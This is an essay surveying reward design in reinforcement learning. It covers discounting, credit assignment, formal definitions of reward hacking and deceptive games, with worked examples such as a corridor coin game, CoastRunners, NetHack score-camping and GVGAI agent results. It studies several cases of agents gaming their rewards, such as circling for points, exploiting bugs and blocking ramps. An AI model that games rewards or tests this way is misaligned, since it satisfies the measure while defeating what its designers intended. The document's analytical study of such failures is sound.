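# Reward Design as a Proxy for Intended Behaviour in Games with Sacrifice, Delayed Payoffs and Penalties

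## Rewards, returns and what a designer wants

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to increase the reward it receives. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a telephone network, and after each action it receives a reward, which is a single number that can be zero or negative. Unlike a supervised learning model, which trains on examples labelled with the right answer, the agent is never shown the correct action. It has to improve over many attempts using only the rewards that followed its actions.

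The designer chooses the reward and hopes that an agent that increases it will behave as intended. Games are a good place to test that hope. Many have clear rewards, and computers can play them quickly and with few resources, which *Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) gives as one reason for their popularity in AI research. The hope is least likely to hold in games where playing well means first investing points, giving up a unit, spending time on a rescue or passing up an easy pickup that turns out to be a trap.

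### One episode of a coin game

In a small invented game, the player starts at the left end of a corridor. A side door next to the player is worth one point and ends the game. The main door is worth five points and is five moves away, at the far end, with two coins worth one point each along the way. The floor has gaps, so after a safe first step the player must choose at every square whether to walk or jump. The wrong choice drops the player into a pit and ends the game. The player wins only by leaving through the main door.

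An episode is one complete play of the game. In this game, the state is where the player stands and which coins remain. The agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, which can include chance. Suppose that the reward is the points gained on each move, and that the agent already has a policy that gets every gap right. Its five moves then bring rewards of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 5.

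The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later ones shrunk. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the designer multiplies a reward for each step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + γ⁴r₅

With γ at 0.9 the episode comes out like this:

| Move | Reward | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safe step) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (first coin) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
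| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 4 (second coin) | 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| 5 (main door) | 5 | 0.6561 | 3.2805 |

The return is about 4.91, although the scoreboard shows 7. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the agent's task as finding the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over random outcomes.

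The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows a given policy. The skilled agent's values are easiest to calculate backwards from the main door. One move from the door, the value is 5. One square earlier it is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the squares before that have values of 4.95, 5.455 and, at the start, 4.91. Each value is the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Many learning algorithms use this relation to correct their estimates, which is how five points at the end of a corridor can influence a choice at the beginning.

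Agents aim to maximise return rather than the next reward because the action with the highest immediate reward often does not lead to the highest return. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage and is low on battery. Hovering over a dense cluster of users earns it more reward immediately, but leaving to recharge earns it more over the whole mission.

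The discount factor γ determines how far ahead the agent looks, so choosing it is part of specifying the behaviour the designer wants. With γ at 0.5 in the corridor, the skilled agent's return falls to 0.94. The side door, which gives one point immediately, is then the better choice even for an agent that never misses a jump, although the game's scoring hasn't changed. Designers usually set γ much closer to 1, but in a long enough game any γ below 1 gives distant rewards almost no weight. At 0.999, a reward 10,000 moves away has a weight of about 0.00005.

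When an agent learns from returns, it is hard to work out which earlier action caused a later reward. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and Marvin Minsky described it in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues give a small example in which an agent makes several choices, but only the first determines whether it receives a reward of 1. The later choices always come just before the reward but do nothing to cause it.

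*"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) defines planning agents as those that use a model of the game to search ahead for a good state before they act. Planning agents and learning agents both rely on the game's points, so a misleading score can mislead either.

### Points, reward, result and intention

"The score" can mean at least four things, and they are unusually distinct in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 that people play in a text terminal. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned the game into a training environment for agents.

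- The points are what the game's own scoreboard counts. In NetHack they depend on, among other things, how deep the player has gone, how many enemies it has killed, how much gold it has collected and what it has learned about potions, scrolls and wands.
- The reward is whatever number the designer passes to the learner. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, trains on a version of NetHack where the reward is the change in score from one step to the next. Added up without a discount, those changes give back the final score. With a discount, points won early count for more than points won late, so the learner and the scoreboard can already rank two games differently.
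- The result is a win or a loss. To win NetHack the player must descend through more than 50 levels, fetch the Amulet of Yendor, escape the dungeon, get through five very hard final levels and offer the amulet to a god. Players call this ascension.
- The intention is what the designer wants, and it may appear nowhere in the code. Küttler and colleagues would count the game as solved only when agents ascend ten times in a row, in dungeons they have never seen, with randomly chosen characters. One lucky win would not do.

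Winning NetHack doesn't require a high score, and some experts try to ascend, or win the game, with as few points as possible. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) gives a minimum score of 12,200 for an ascension, compared with an average of 6.98 million across a sample of 20,000 winning human games. Progress in the game can also fail to reflect the skilled play a designer wants, since hand-written bots have often advanced by exploiting bugs in older versions.

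In the NetHack competition that Hambro and colleagues describe, the organisers ranked entries first by number of ascensions (wins), then by median score, then by mean score. No agent came close to ascending, so the ranking depended entirely on points. The winner's median score was 5,300, only a little above what the NetHack community considers beginner level. Some entries kept their characters on the top floors, away from dangerous monsters, and many of those characters probably starved there. Others ended an episode once they had reached a certain score, to save time.

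*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, reports that high-scoring agents learned to "camp" on early levels and kill monsters there repeatedly. But the organisers describe an intentional restriction to the upper levels, and the top three places went to bots with hand-coded strategies and no neural network. The entrants therefore probably chose at least some of the camping themselves. I wouldn't attribute that part to machine learning, because people also play for points when they are ranked on them.

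*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* deals with the gap by training its agents on the score but measuring their progress mainly with a metric from BALROG, a set of six games and puzzles for testing language-model agents. The metric estimates the chance that a human player who had got as far as the agent would go on to ascend.

### Why designers use points at all

The obvious remedy is to replace the points with an outcome reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Common advice in the field is to reward the win and leave the method to the agent, because a chess program rewarded for captures may learn to take pieces and lose the game.

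An untrained agent may never win. If it acts at random, it has to pick the corridor over the side door and then guess right at four gaps, which happens about once in 32 episodes, often enough to learn from. With twenty gaps, the chance of getting across falls below one in a million. Until the first win, every episode has a return of zero, so the agent has no way to tell which policies are better.

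NetHack is much harder than the example with twenty gaps. The original learning environment offers 93 actions at each step, and successful expert games usually last tens of thousands of turns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent's actions in one part of the dungeon may also have unexpected consequences far away. This makes credit assignment hard even when something good happens. Dharna and colleagues write that ascension is easy to detect but so rare that rewarding it alone gives no usable signal. Küttler and colleagues reached the same practical conclusion in 2020 and recommended maximising the score as a "sensible proxy" for gradual progress, although they doubted that this would be enough to solve the game.

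Points therefore guide the learner towards a result it could not otherwise reach. The reward the agent trains on is then a proxy reward, and the reward that would express the designer's goal is the true reward. A game's score is a convenient proxy because it already exists, but the game's makers tuned it to teach and entertain people. The agent has only the score to learn from, so it lacks a human player's knowledge that the point of a race is to finish it.

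### Two ways for a score to fail

A score can fail because the wrong behaviour maximises it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent scored more by circling a lagoon and hitting targets than it could have by finishing the course. Researchers use the terms "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" for doing well on the stated objective without doing what the designer intended.

A score can also fail when the highest-scoring behaviour is what the designer wants, because the learner has trouble finding that behaviour. In DeceptiCoins, a game built to mislead agents, a few nearby coins draw the player onto a path that cuts it off from a larger number of coins further away. Such a reward is deceptive because its early or nearby points lead a limited learner away from the policy with the highest return.

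The corridor can produce both failures with the same scoreboard. With γ at 0.5, the side door has the highest return, so a perfect agent takes it. With γ at 0.9, the long walk is worth 4.91 and the side door 1, so the route the designer wants has the highest return. But a beginner that guesses at every gap, once in the corridor, has one chance in two of reaching the first coin, one in eight of reaching the second and one in sixteen of reaching the main door. Its expected return from setting out is 0.45 + 0.09 + 0.21, or about 0.75, so on its experience so far the side door is better. If it acts on that experience, it takes the side door more often, practises the jumps less, and may never discover that the long walk is worth more.

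In both cases, an observer would see an agent leave by the side door. More practice, or a push to keep exploring, can correct the beginner but will not help the agent with γ at 0.5, which needs a different reward or a different discount. Anderson and colleagues point out that deceptive games cannot mislead an agent with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the rules, because an exhaustive search finds the best strategy. But no amount of search helps when the best strategy under the score is not the one the designer wants, since a stronger agent finds that strategy more reliably.

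Real cases are harder to classify. Dharna and colleagues present the NetHack camping as reward hacking, which suggests that the score's maximum is in the wrong place. But the average winning human game scores more than a thousand times the competition winner's median, so an agent that was good at collecting points would probably leave the top floors. Camping looks more like the behaviour of a weak player that collects only the points it can reach.

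## When a score is a poor stand-in for the goal

Whether the NetHack camping counts as gaming depends on the definition, and researchers have proposed several that disagree about such cases. Most of them compare the proxy reward with the true reward, meaning the one that would rank policies as the designer would rank them, even if nobody has written it down. Under either reward, the expected return of a policy π is a weighted sum:

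J(π) = sum over all states s and actions a of F(s, a) × R(s, a)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy π takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. F depends only on the game and the policy, so replacing the proxy reward with the true one changes only R.

Under the everyday definition of specification gaming, somebody has to look at the behaviour and judge whether it was what the designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes researchers who wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. The formal definitions are meant to replace the observer's judgement with an inequality.

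### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set, π, to another, π′, raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no two policies in the set have this property, the rewards are unhackable.

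One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy reward counts only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order, so the pair of rewards is hackable. A smaller omission can be harmless. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, it never reverses the order of two choices, because the missing room can't outweigh a room that the proxy counts. Wrong weights can be harmless too. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone.

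These safe cases disappear once the robot can act randomly. Under the proxy that leaves out only the kitchen, a robot that always cleans just the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Another robot cleans the whole house one time in six and otherwise does nothing, so its average proxy return is 0.33 and its average true return is 0.5. The proxy gives the second robot the higher score even though its true return is lower.

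The main theorem generalises this. Skalse and colleagues call a reward trivial if it gives every policy the same return, and call two rewards equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable with respect to each other must be equivalent. A non-trivial proxy is therefore completely safe only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

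The proof is short for policies that can depend on their earlier actions in the episode. If two rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. A mixed policy can choose between these two by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode. As the weight on the best policy rises from 0 to 1, both returns rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum. Any other policy π therefore has the same proxy return as the mixed policy with some weight α, and the same true return as the one with some weight β. If α and β differ, the mixed policy with a weight halfway between them has a higher return than π under one reward and a lower return under the other, which makes the pair hackable. So α must equal β for every policy, and the two rewards rank policies identically. Policies that depend only on the current state cannot use the result of an earlier coin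 toss, so for them Skalse and colleagues rely on the weighted-sum form of the return.

The theorem still holds if the set contains only policies close to the best, or only policies that nearly always pick the same action in a given state. It fails for a finite list of policies, because there is always a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring that the visit counts F of the listed policies not all lie on one straight line. If they do, any non-trivial reward ranks the policies either in their order along the line or in reverse, so any two such rewards give the same ranking or opposite ones.

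Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. It treats the proxy and true rewards symmetrically, so it also counts complicated behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

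The corridor game shows this strictness. Let the true reward be 1 for leaving by the main door. With γ at 0.9, the skilled walk is the best policy under both the points and the true reward. But a beginner that guesses at every gap has an expected return of about 0.75 in points and wins one game in sixteen, while an agent that takes the side door gets 1 point and never wins. Switching from guessing to the side door raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the rewards are hackable even though they have the same best policy. Hackability therefore doesn't distinguish a score whose best policy is wrong from one that only misleads a learner on the way to the right policy.

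### Proxies that work until the agent optimises them

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a pair of rewards can be hackable without the agent gaming anything. For example, an agent trained on the true reward with its sign reversed would do terribly, but nobody would call this gaming, because the reversed reward was never a reasonable proxy. Designers choose a proxy because it seems to track the goal in the kind of behaviour they have in mind.

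The definition therefore begins with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

r = average of [(R_proxy − its mean) / its standard deviation] × [(R_true − its mean) / its standard deviation], with r > 0

Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy:

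J_true(π) < J_true(π_base)

Laidlaw and colleagues call the proxy itself hackable if a policy with the highest possible proxy return falls below this threshold.

They test the definition on a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a road with many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Under the base policy, in which every car drives roughly as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The median true return fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380, compared with −930 for cars trained on the true reward. In four other environments, including one that trains a language model on a learned reward, the proxy also correlated with the true reward under the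 base policy, and optimising it reduced the true return below the base policy's.

The correlation definition excludes absurd proxies, and its test is whether training left the designer worse off than a known alternative. It also allows a proxy to be badly wrong in states the base policy never visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that an agent might exploit exactly these states under heavy optimisation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the correlation definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

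In the corridor, it separates a flawed proxy from a failure of learning, which hackability groups together. With the guessing beginner as the base policy and γ at 0.5, the policy with the highest return in points leaves by the side door and never wins, so the points are a hackable proxy. With γ at 0.9, the policy with the highest return always wins, so the points are not hackable. An agent that got stuck at the side door would still do worse than the beginner, but the fault would lie in its learning.

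### How bad the trained policy is

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that one can't tell from hackability whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful. For example, if the cleaning robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic, it may clean only the attic, but the house is still cleaner than it would be without a robot.

They have a similar objection to the correlation definition. The designer can choose any base policy, so a trained policy may do worse than a very good base policy and still do some good. A single threshold also can't distinguish a policy that is slightly worse from one that is disastrous.

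Marklund and colleagues propose two reference values instead. The baseline value is the expected true return if nobody deploys an agent at all. The orthogonal value is the expected true return of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, it comes from the probability distribution with the shortest description, independent of the true reward. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

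V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In the paper's worked example on a grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent with a return of 3.9 has undone half of the benefit people had built up. A household robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline.

The objection to hackability is sound, and Skalse and colleagues had made part of it themselves. For games, though, the new reference values are less useful than a base policy. If nobody deploys an agent, nobody plays, and a boat that never leaves the starting line does no better in the race than one that goes in circles. A designer usually wants to know whether the agent plays worse than a person or an older program would, and a base policy can provide that comparison.

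### Three kinds of error

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort the errors in a score into three kinds. A score has the wrong weights if it counts the right things in the wrong proportions. It uses the wrong measure if it tracks a different quantity from the one that matters, which they call an ontological error. Its scope is too narrow if it measures the right quantity in only part of the world or for only part of the time.

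The table sorts examples from several sources, and two of the examples are new here. *TextQuests* (2025), a test of language models on Infocom's text adventures, found the games' built-in scores a weak guide to progress, because their makers wanted to reward exploration and cleverness. A player can finish *Moonmist* or *Witness* without the maximum score. Dharna and colleagues report the second example, in which StarCraft II agents let enemy shields recover so they could damage the shields again.

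| What the designer wants | What the score counts | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A clean house, above all the kitchen | Every room equally | Wrong weights |
| Short commutes and low emissions | Both, with too small a penalty for acceleration | Wrong weights |
| Short commutes | Average speed | Wrong measure |
| A red block on top of a blue one | Height of the red block's bottom face | Wrong measure |
| Defeated enemies | Damage, including damage to shields that grow back | Wrong measure |
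| A finished text adventure | Exploration and cleverness | Wrong measure |
| Free-flowing traffic across a city | Speed on the highways | Too narrow a scope |
| A clean house | The attic | Too narrow a scope |
| An object in a robot's grip | How the grip looks from one camera | Too narrow a scope |

These kinds of flaw overlap. For example, rewarding only the attic is the same as giving the other rooms a weight of zero. The classification is mainly useful for fixing the reward, since a designer can correct a weight by changing a number but has to replace a wrong measure.

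A faulty score does not always do harm. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies, and only five of them lowered the true reward. In the Atari game Riverraid, they rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game's own score. Agents that survived longer also passed more checkpoints, so the true reward rose too.

Some of the Riverraid agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, which earned them a high reward for surviving. This bug falls outside the three kinds because it is in the game's code. Dharna and colleagues distinguish reward hacking caused by a loosely constrained environment from reward hacking caused by a flawed reward, although they call the boundary fuzzy. A walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, described by Krakovna and colleagues,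 also exploited a loosely constrained environment.

### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the first-hand account of CoastRunners. Most people would think the goal of the game is to finish quickly, ideally in first place. But the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal, and had included the game in a racing benchmark.

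The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average.

The score in OpenAI's boat-racing game rewards hitting targets as a stand-in for progress through the race, so an agent can exploit it by circling without finishing. If a player who finishes scores 100 and the circling boat scores 120, the score ranks the boat higher, while any reward for finishing would rank the player higher. According to OpenAI, completing the course normally cannot score as high as circling. Unlike the beginner in the corridor, the agent would therefore not be expected to learn the intended behaviour with more practice.

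The correlation definition is harder to apply. If human players are the base policy and the true reward is 1 at the finish line and 0 everywhere else, no move earns both points and the true reward unless there is a target on the line. Without one, the correlation is slightly negative, so the score does not qualify as a proxy. If the true reward is instead given for each metre of progress, the correlation is probably positive, because a player who keeps moving along the route passes more targets. The boat is then a clear case of reward hacking. Both versions of the true reward rank finishing above circling, so whether the boat counts as reward hacking depends on how the goal is written down.

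The layout of the course also affects whether points are a good proxy. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had had no lagoon. Skalse and colleagues define hackability for a particular environment because a reward that is a good proxy in one environment can be a bad one in another.

### Camping in NetHack

NetHack's score counts depth along with several other things, and its main flaw is how it weights them. One team in the 2021 competition said that fighting monsters accounts for most of the score. *BALROG* (2024) argues that the total is a poor measure of progress, since people win with scores from a few hundred thousand to several million. *MaestroMotif* (2024) compared agents on navigation and interaction tasks and found that maximising the score did not match what the NetHack community values, even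 for agents that had learned by imitating an expert.

The score and the goal of ascending are certainly a hackable pair. Hambro and colleagues report that when the winning bot played a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, about one game in twenty passed 30,000 points, more than twice the minimum for an ascension. A policy that reliably matched those high-scoring games would outscore an expert who ascends with the fewest possible points, but it would do worse at ascending.

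But that doesn't settle whether the camping was a hack. If the true reward is ascension and the base policy is one of the bots, the true reward is zero in every game, so the score has no variation to correlate with and no policy can fall below the base. If the base policy is an expert human, every bot falls far below it, whether it camped or not. The correlation definition gives a useful answer only if the true reward measures partial progress, such as depth, because a bot that camps permanently would then do worse than one that descends.

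Staying on one level was sometimes preparation for going deeper. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the winning bot stayed on the first dungeon level until its character reached experience level 8, then went down quickly. An observer who watched only the first part of a game could not tell whether the bot was preparing or gaming the score.

Other entries appear never to have left the upper levels of the dungeon. The median score over characters of every type ended up deciding the ranking, so teams had a strong reason to improve their weakest characters, which survive longer on those levels. Hambro and colleagues conclude that many teams raised their scores at the expense of going deeper. The entries that stayed near the top are best described as specification gaming by the teams, who knew the goal of the game but built for the ranking.

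A better metric may not fully solve this problem. The organisers suggested giving credit for specific achievements along the way. The BALROG metric estimates progress from the dungeon level and from the character's experience level, then uses the higher estimate. An agent can therefore still register progress by killing monsters on the first level.

### Clumsy play and unclear intentions

Gaming means getting a good score in a way that undermines the goal. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post that introduced a master list of cases, reserves the term for behaviour that is clearly a hack rather than just a suboptimal solution. An unskilled agent that falls into a pit does badly on both the score and the goal, so few people would call its behaviour gaming.

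Not all the formal definitions separate reward hacking from poor learning. Hackability is a property of a pair of reward functions, so it doesn't classify individual policies. Under the correlation definition, a policy that trained on the proxy and learned badly could do worse than the base policy on the true reward and count as reward hacking. Marklund and colleagues restate that definition to also require that the policy beat the base policy on the proxy. This excludes the beginner in the pit but still includes the circling boat.

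Whether a surprising strategy is a hack depends on what the designer intended, not on how skilful it is. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, a pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts, and write that there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart. Move 37 was welcome because the designers wanted AlphaGo to win. The designer's intent is often vague, however. OpenAI's description of CoastRunners doesn't specify whether a slow first place is better than a fast second. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants loopholes in text games for language-model agents, tells the agents to follow the rules of the game but deliberately doesn't specify what they may do with the files around it.

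Marklund and colleagues assume that designers could write down their preferences if they had enough time. Until then, they treat the true reward as a random quantity whose probabilities express the designer's uncertainty. Their assumption about designers may be too optimistic, since a designer may have no view about a strategy until an agent finds it. Skalse and colleagues also cite a proof that rewards based on the current state and action cannot express every way a designer might rank policies.

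The definitions require different amounts of precision from the designer. A designer can show that a score is hackable by ranking two policies, and in CoastRunners almost anyone would rank a boat that finishes the race above one that burns in a lagoon. To calculate a correlation, the designer has to assign a number to every state and action that the base policy visits. The intended behaviour in CoastRunners is clear enough to show that the score is wrong, but too vague for the designer to measure the size of the error.

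## Immediate points that lead away from the highest score

An agent can also fail in a game whose score is exactly what the designer wants. The beginner in the corridor does this if it settles for the side door when γ is 0.9. The score needs no correction, but it is a deceptive reward because its nearby points lead a limited learner away from the policy with the highest return.

Anderson and colleagues treat the reward as a heuristic, a rough guide to how far the agent is from the best policy. In search theory, a heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the distance to the goal. A deceptive reward is inadmissible because it makes a path that starts without points look further from the best policy than it is. This deception doesn't involve false information, since Anderson and colleagues gave their agents the full rules and the current state of every game.

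### Deceptive problems in evolutionary search

The idea comes from research on genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, often written as strings of ones and zeros. It scores each string, copies the high scorers, flips a few bits at random and splices pairs of strings together. Forrest and Mitchell (1993), in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, explain why people expected this to work. Every string is a sample of many shorter patterns, such as "starts with 1". According to the building blocks hypothesis, the algorithm first finds short patterns that score well on average, then combines them into longer ones.

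Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, trace the original definition of deception to David Goldberg in 1987. A problem is deceptive if combining the good short patterns does not lead to the best string. Three switches are enough for an example:

| Switches on | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 |

The best setting has all three switches on, but the four settings with the first switch on have an average score of 3.75, compared with 4.5 for the four with it off. The same holds for the other two switches. Averages for pairs of switches also favour turning them off. Settings with the first two switches off average 6.5, compared with 5 when both are on and 2.5 when only one is on. An algorithm that follows these averages ends up with every switch off and a score of 8. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) calls such an end point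 a "deceptive attractor". In a fully deceptive problem with a single best setting, the attractor must be the exact opposite of that setting, as it is here.

Lehman and Stanley give the woven finger trap as a physical example. Getting free starts with pushing the fingers together, because the obvious move, pulling them apart, tightens the trap. Their remedy is novelty search, which ignores the objective and favours any behaviour unlike those already found. In a deceptive maze, it produced successful robot controllers after significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded getting closer to the goal. *BEACON* (2024) applies the same idea to a maze in which a controller with eight adjustable numbers has 300 steps to bring a ball to its goal. The search looks for new final positions, and the reward only measures success.

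Lehman and Stanley conclude that pursuing the objective at all may be a mistake. That goes a little far. The objective was a bad guide for the search, but it was still the right goal, and the experimenter needs it to recognise a robot that has solved the maze.

Researchers have disagreed about how much of the difficulty in search comes from deception. Darrell Whitley concluded in 1991, in a claim cited by Anderson and colleagues, that only problems with some deception are challenging. But Jones and Forrest, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, found that some deceptive problems are easy and some hard problems are not deceptive. Forrest and Mitchell also treat deception as only one of several independent causes of difficulty.

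Lehman and Stanley define deceptive problems more loosely, as those where a reasonable algorithm won't reach the objective in a reasonable time. By that definition, a NetHack agent rewarded only for ascending would face a deceptive problem, even though no points lead it away from ascending. I think the narrower definition is more useful to a designer, because an agent that never receives a reward needs more points, while an agent that is pursuing the wrong points may need fewer.

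### Greed, smoothness and generality

Anderson and colleagues applied the idea to video games. An agent with limited time can't examine every future, so it relies on assumptions about which ones are worth examining. They described three traps, each designed to violate one of these assumptions.

In a greed trap, the designer places a small early reward so that taking it puts a larger one out of reach. The trap exploits the assumption that points now lead to more points later. Anderson and colleagues count delayed payoffs as a subtype of greed trap, with the games Invest and Flower as examples.

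A smoothness trap exploits the assumption that good solutions lie close to other good solutions. The designer surrounds the best route with fatal mistakes, so an agent that samples a few possible futures sees mostly losses there and looks elsewhere. Bontrager and colleagues point out that an evolutionary algorithm may then be less likely to find the best solution than a random search. Anderson's doctoral thesis, *General Video Game Playing using Ensemble Decision Systems* (2020), gives the gaps in Super Mario as an example. A person sees that a running jump will clear a gap, but with most random combinations of running and jumping, Mario falls in.

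A generality trap exploits the assumption that an object will keep having the same effect. In WaferThinMints, for example, eating mints earns points until the player eats too many and dies.

A game can contain more than one trap. The corridor has a greed trap in its side door and a smoothness trap in its gaps. A game's classification isn't fixed either, since Anderson's thesis lists Invest under both greed and smoothness.

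### Three games and their points

DeceptiCoins is the simplest greed trap. The player chooses between two paths, and a wall closes behind it once it enters one. One path has coins near the start, worth a point each, and the other has more coins further away. Both lead to an exit that wins the game, so the player can lose the first level only by running out of time. The second level adds piranhas that chase the player, so it has to lure them down one path and leave by the other. On the third level, a simple path leads to the exit and a risky one leads to many coins. If the player spends too long collecting them, piranhas block its way out.

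DeceptiZelda is a smoothness trap. On its first level, the player can earn one point for picking up a key and one more for leaving through a nearby door. Or the player can go down a corridor of spiders, each worth two points if killed and fatal if touched, to reach an exit worth ten points. The second level replaces the ten-point exit with coins, so the player has to go in, collect them and come back.

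Butterflies, a game already in the collection that Anderson and colleagues were using, prompted their work. The player earns two points for each butterfly and wins by catching them all. A butterfly that touches a cocoon opens it and releases more butterflies, and the player loses if no cocoons remain. According to Anderson's thesis, catching every butterfly immediately earns about 20 to 30 points, while guarding one cocoon and letting the others open can earn 50 to 60.

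### Thirty-six planning agents

The games run in the General Video Game AI framework (GVGAI), which hosts a competition for programs that play games their programmers haven't seen. The agents in the 2018 study were planners, and each could try out moves in a simulator of the game. Bontrager and colleagues give the time limit as 40 milliseconds per action. With six possible actions, there are about 60 million sequences of ten moves, so an agent can check only a small fraction of them in that time.

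Anderson and colleagues ran 36 agents from past competitions ten times each on eleven levels. They called a run rational if it met a standard for that level, usually a minimum score.

| Level | Standard for a rational run | Rational runs out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | Takes the richer path | 116 |
| DeceptiCoins 2 | Wins with at least 5 points | 79 |
| DeceptiCoins 3 | Wins with at least 10 points | 138 |
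| DeceptiZelda 1 | Wins with at least 10 points | 4 |
| DeceptiZelda 2 | Completes the risky route and returns | 13 |
| Butterflies | Wins with more than 30 points | 158 |

Over all eleven levels, 1,062 of the 3,960 runs (27%) were rational. No agent solved every level, and none was best on all of them. IceLab, which came first overall, had two rational runs out of ten on Butterflies, while Greedy Search, which came 33rd, had nine.

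On the first DeceptiCoins level, seven agents took the richer path every time and 16 never did, so the outcome depended mostly on how each agent searched and little on chance. Surprisingly, one of the seven was Greedy Search. *Game Mechanic Alignment Theory* (Green, Khalifa and colleagues, 2021) describes it as looking only one step ahead for a win or a gain in score, so it should be the easiest agent to catch in a greed trap. It may have avoided the trap by accident, for example by moving in a default direction when no coin was within one step. It had no rational runs on the other two DeceptiCoins levels.

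The DeceptiZelda results don't fit the theory of traps neatly. Anderson and colleagues name genetic algorithms as a typical target of the smoothness trap, because they assume that similar solutions have similar scores. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with 25 agents and 20 runs per level, agents using genetic algorithms did better than most others. The numbers are small. Only 24 of the 1,000 runs over the two levels were rational, including 11 by two genetic algorithms and nine by one agent that combines several methods.

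The usual competition leaders did worse. Six agents that tended to finish in the official top five came 2nd, 4th, 7th, 8th, 9th and 15th. IceLab and MH2015, two agents that had never officially placed higher than tenth, came first and third.

Part of this reshuffling comes from the ranking rule, which counted the levels on which an agent was rational at least once. MH2015 was rational at least once on eight levels, but in only 31 of its 110 runs. If the ranking had used total rational runs, MH2015 would have come 19th, and two of the usual leaders, YoloBot and YBCriber, would have tied for second. Some other leaders would have fallen further, so the loss of rank would remain but be less uniform than the published order suggests.

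### Winning early and scoring high

The word "rational" fits only if the agent ought to maximise points. According to Anderson's thesis, however, the GVGAI competition's organisers compare agents on each game first by number of wins. Average score only breaks ties, and time breaks any that remain. An agent that catches every butterfly immediately has done what the competition rewards most, yet it counts as deceived in the 2018 study.

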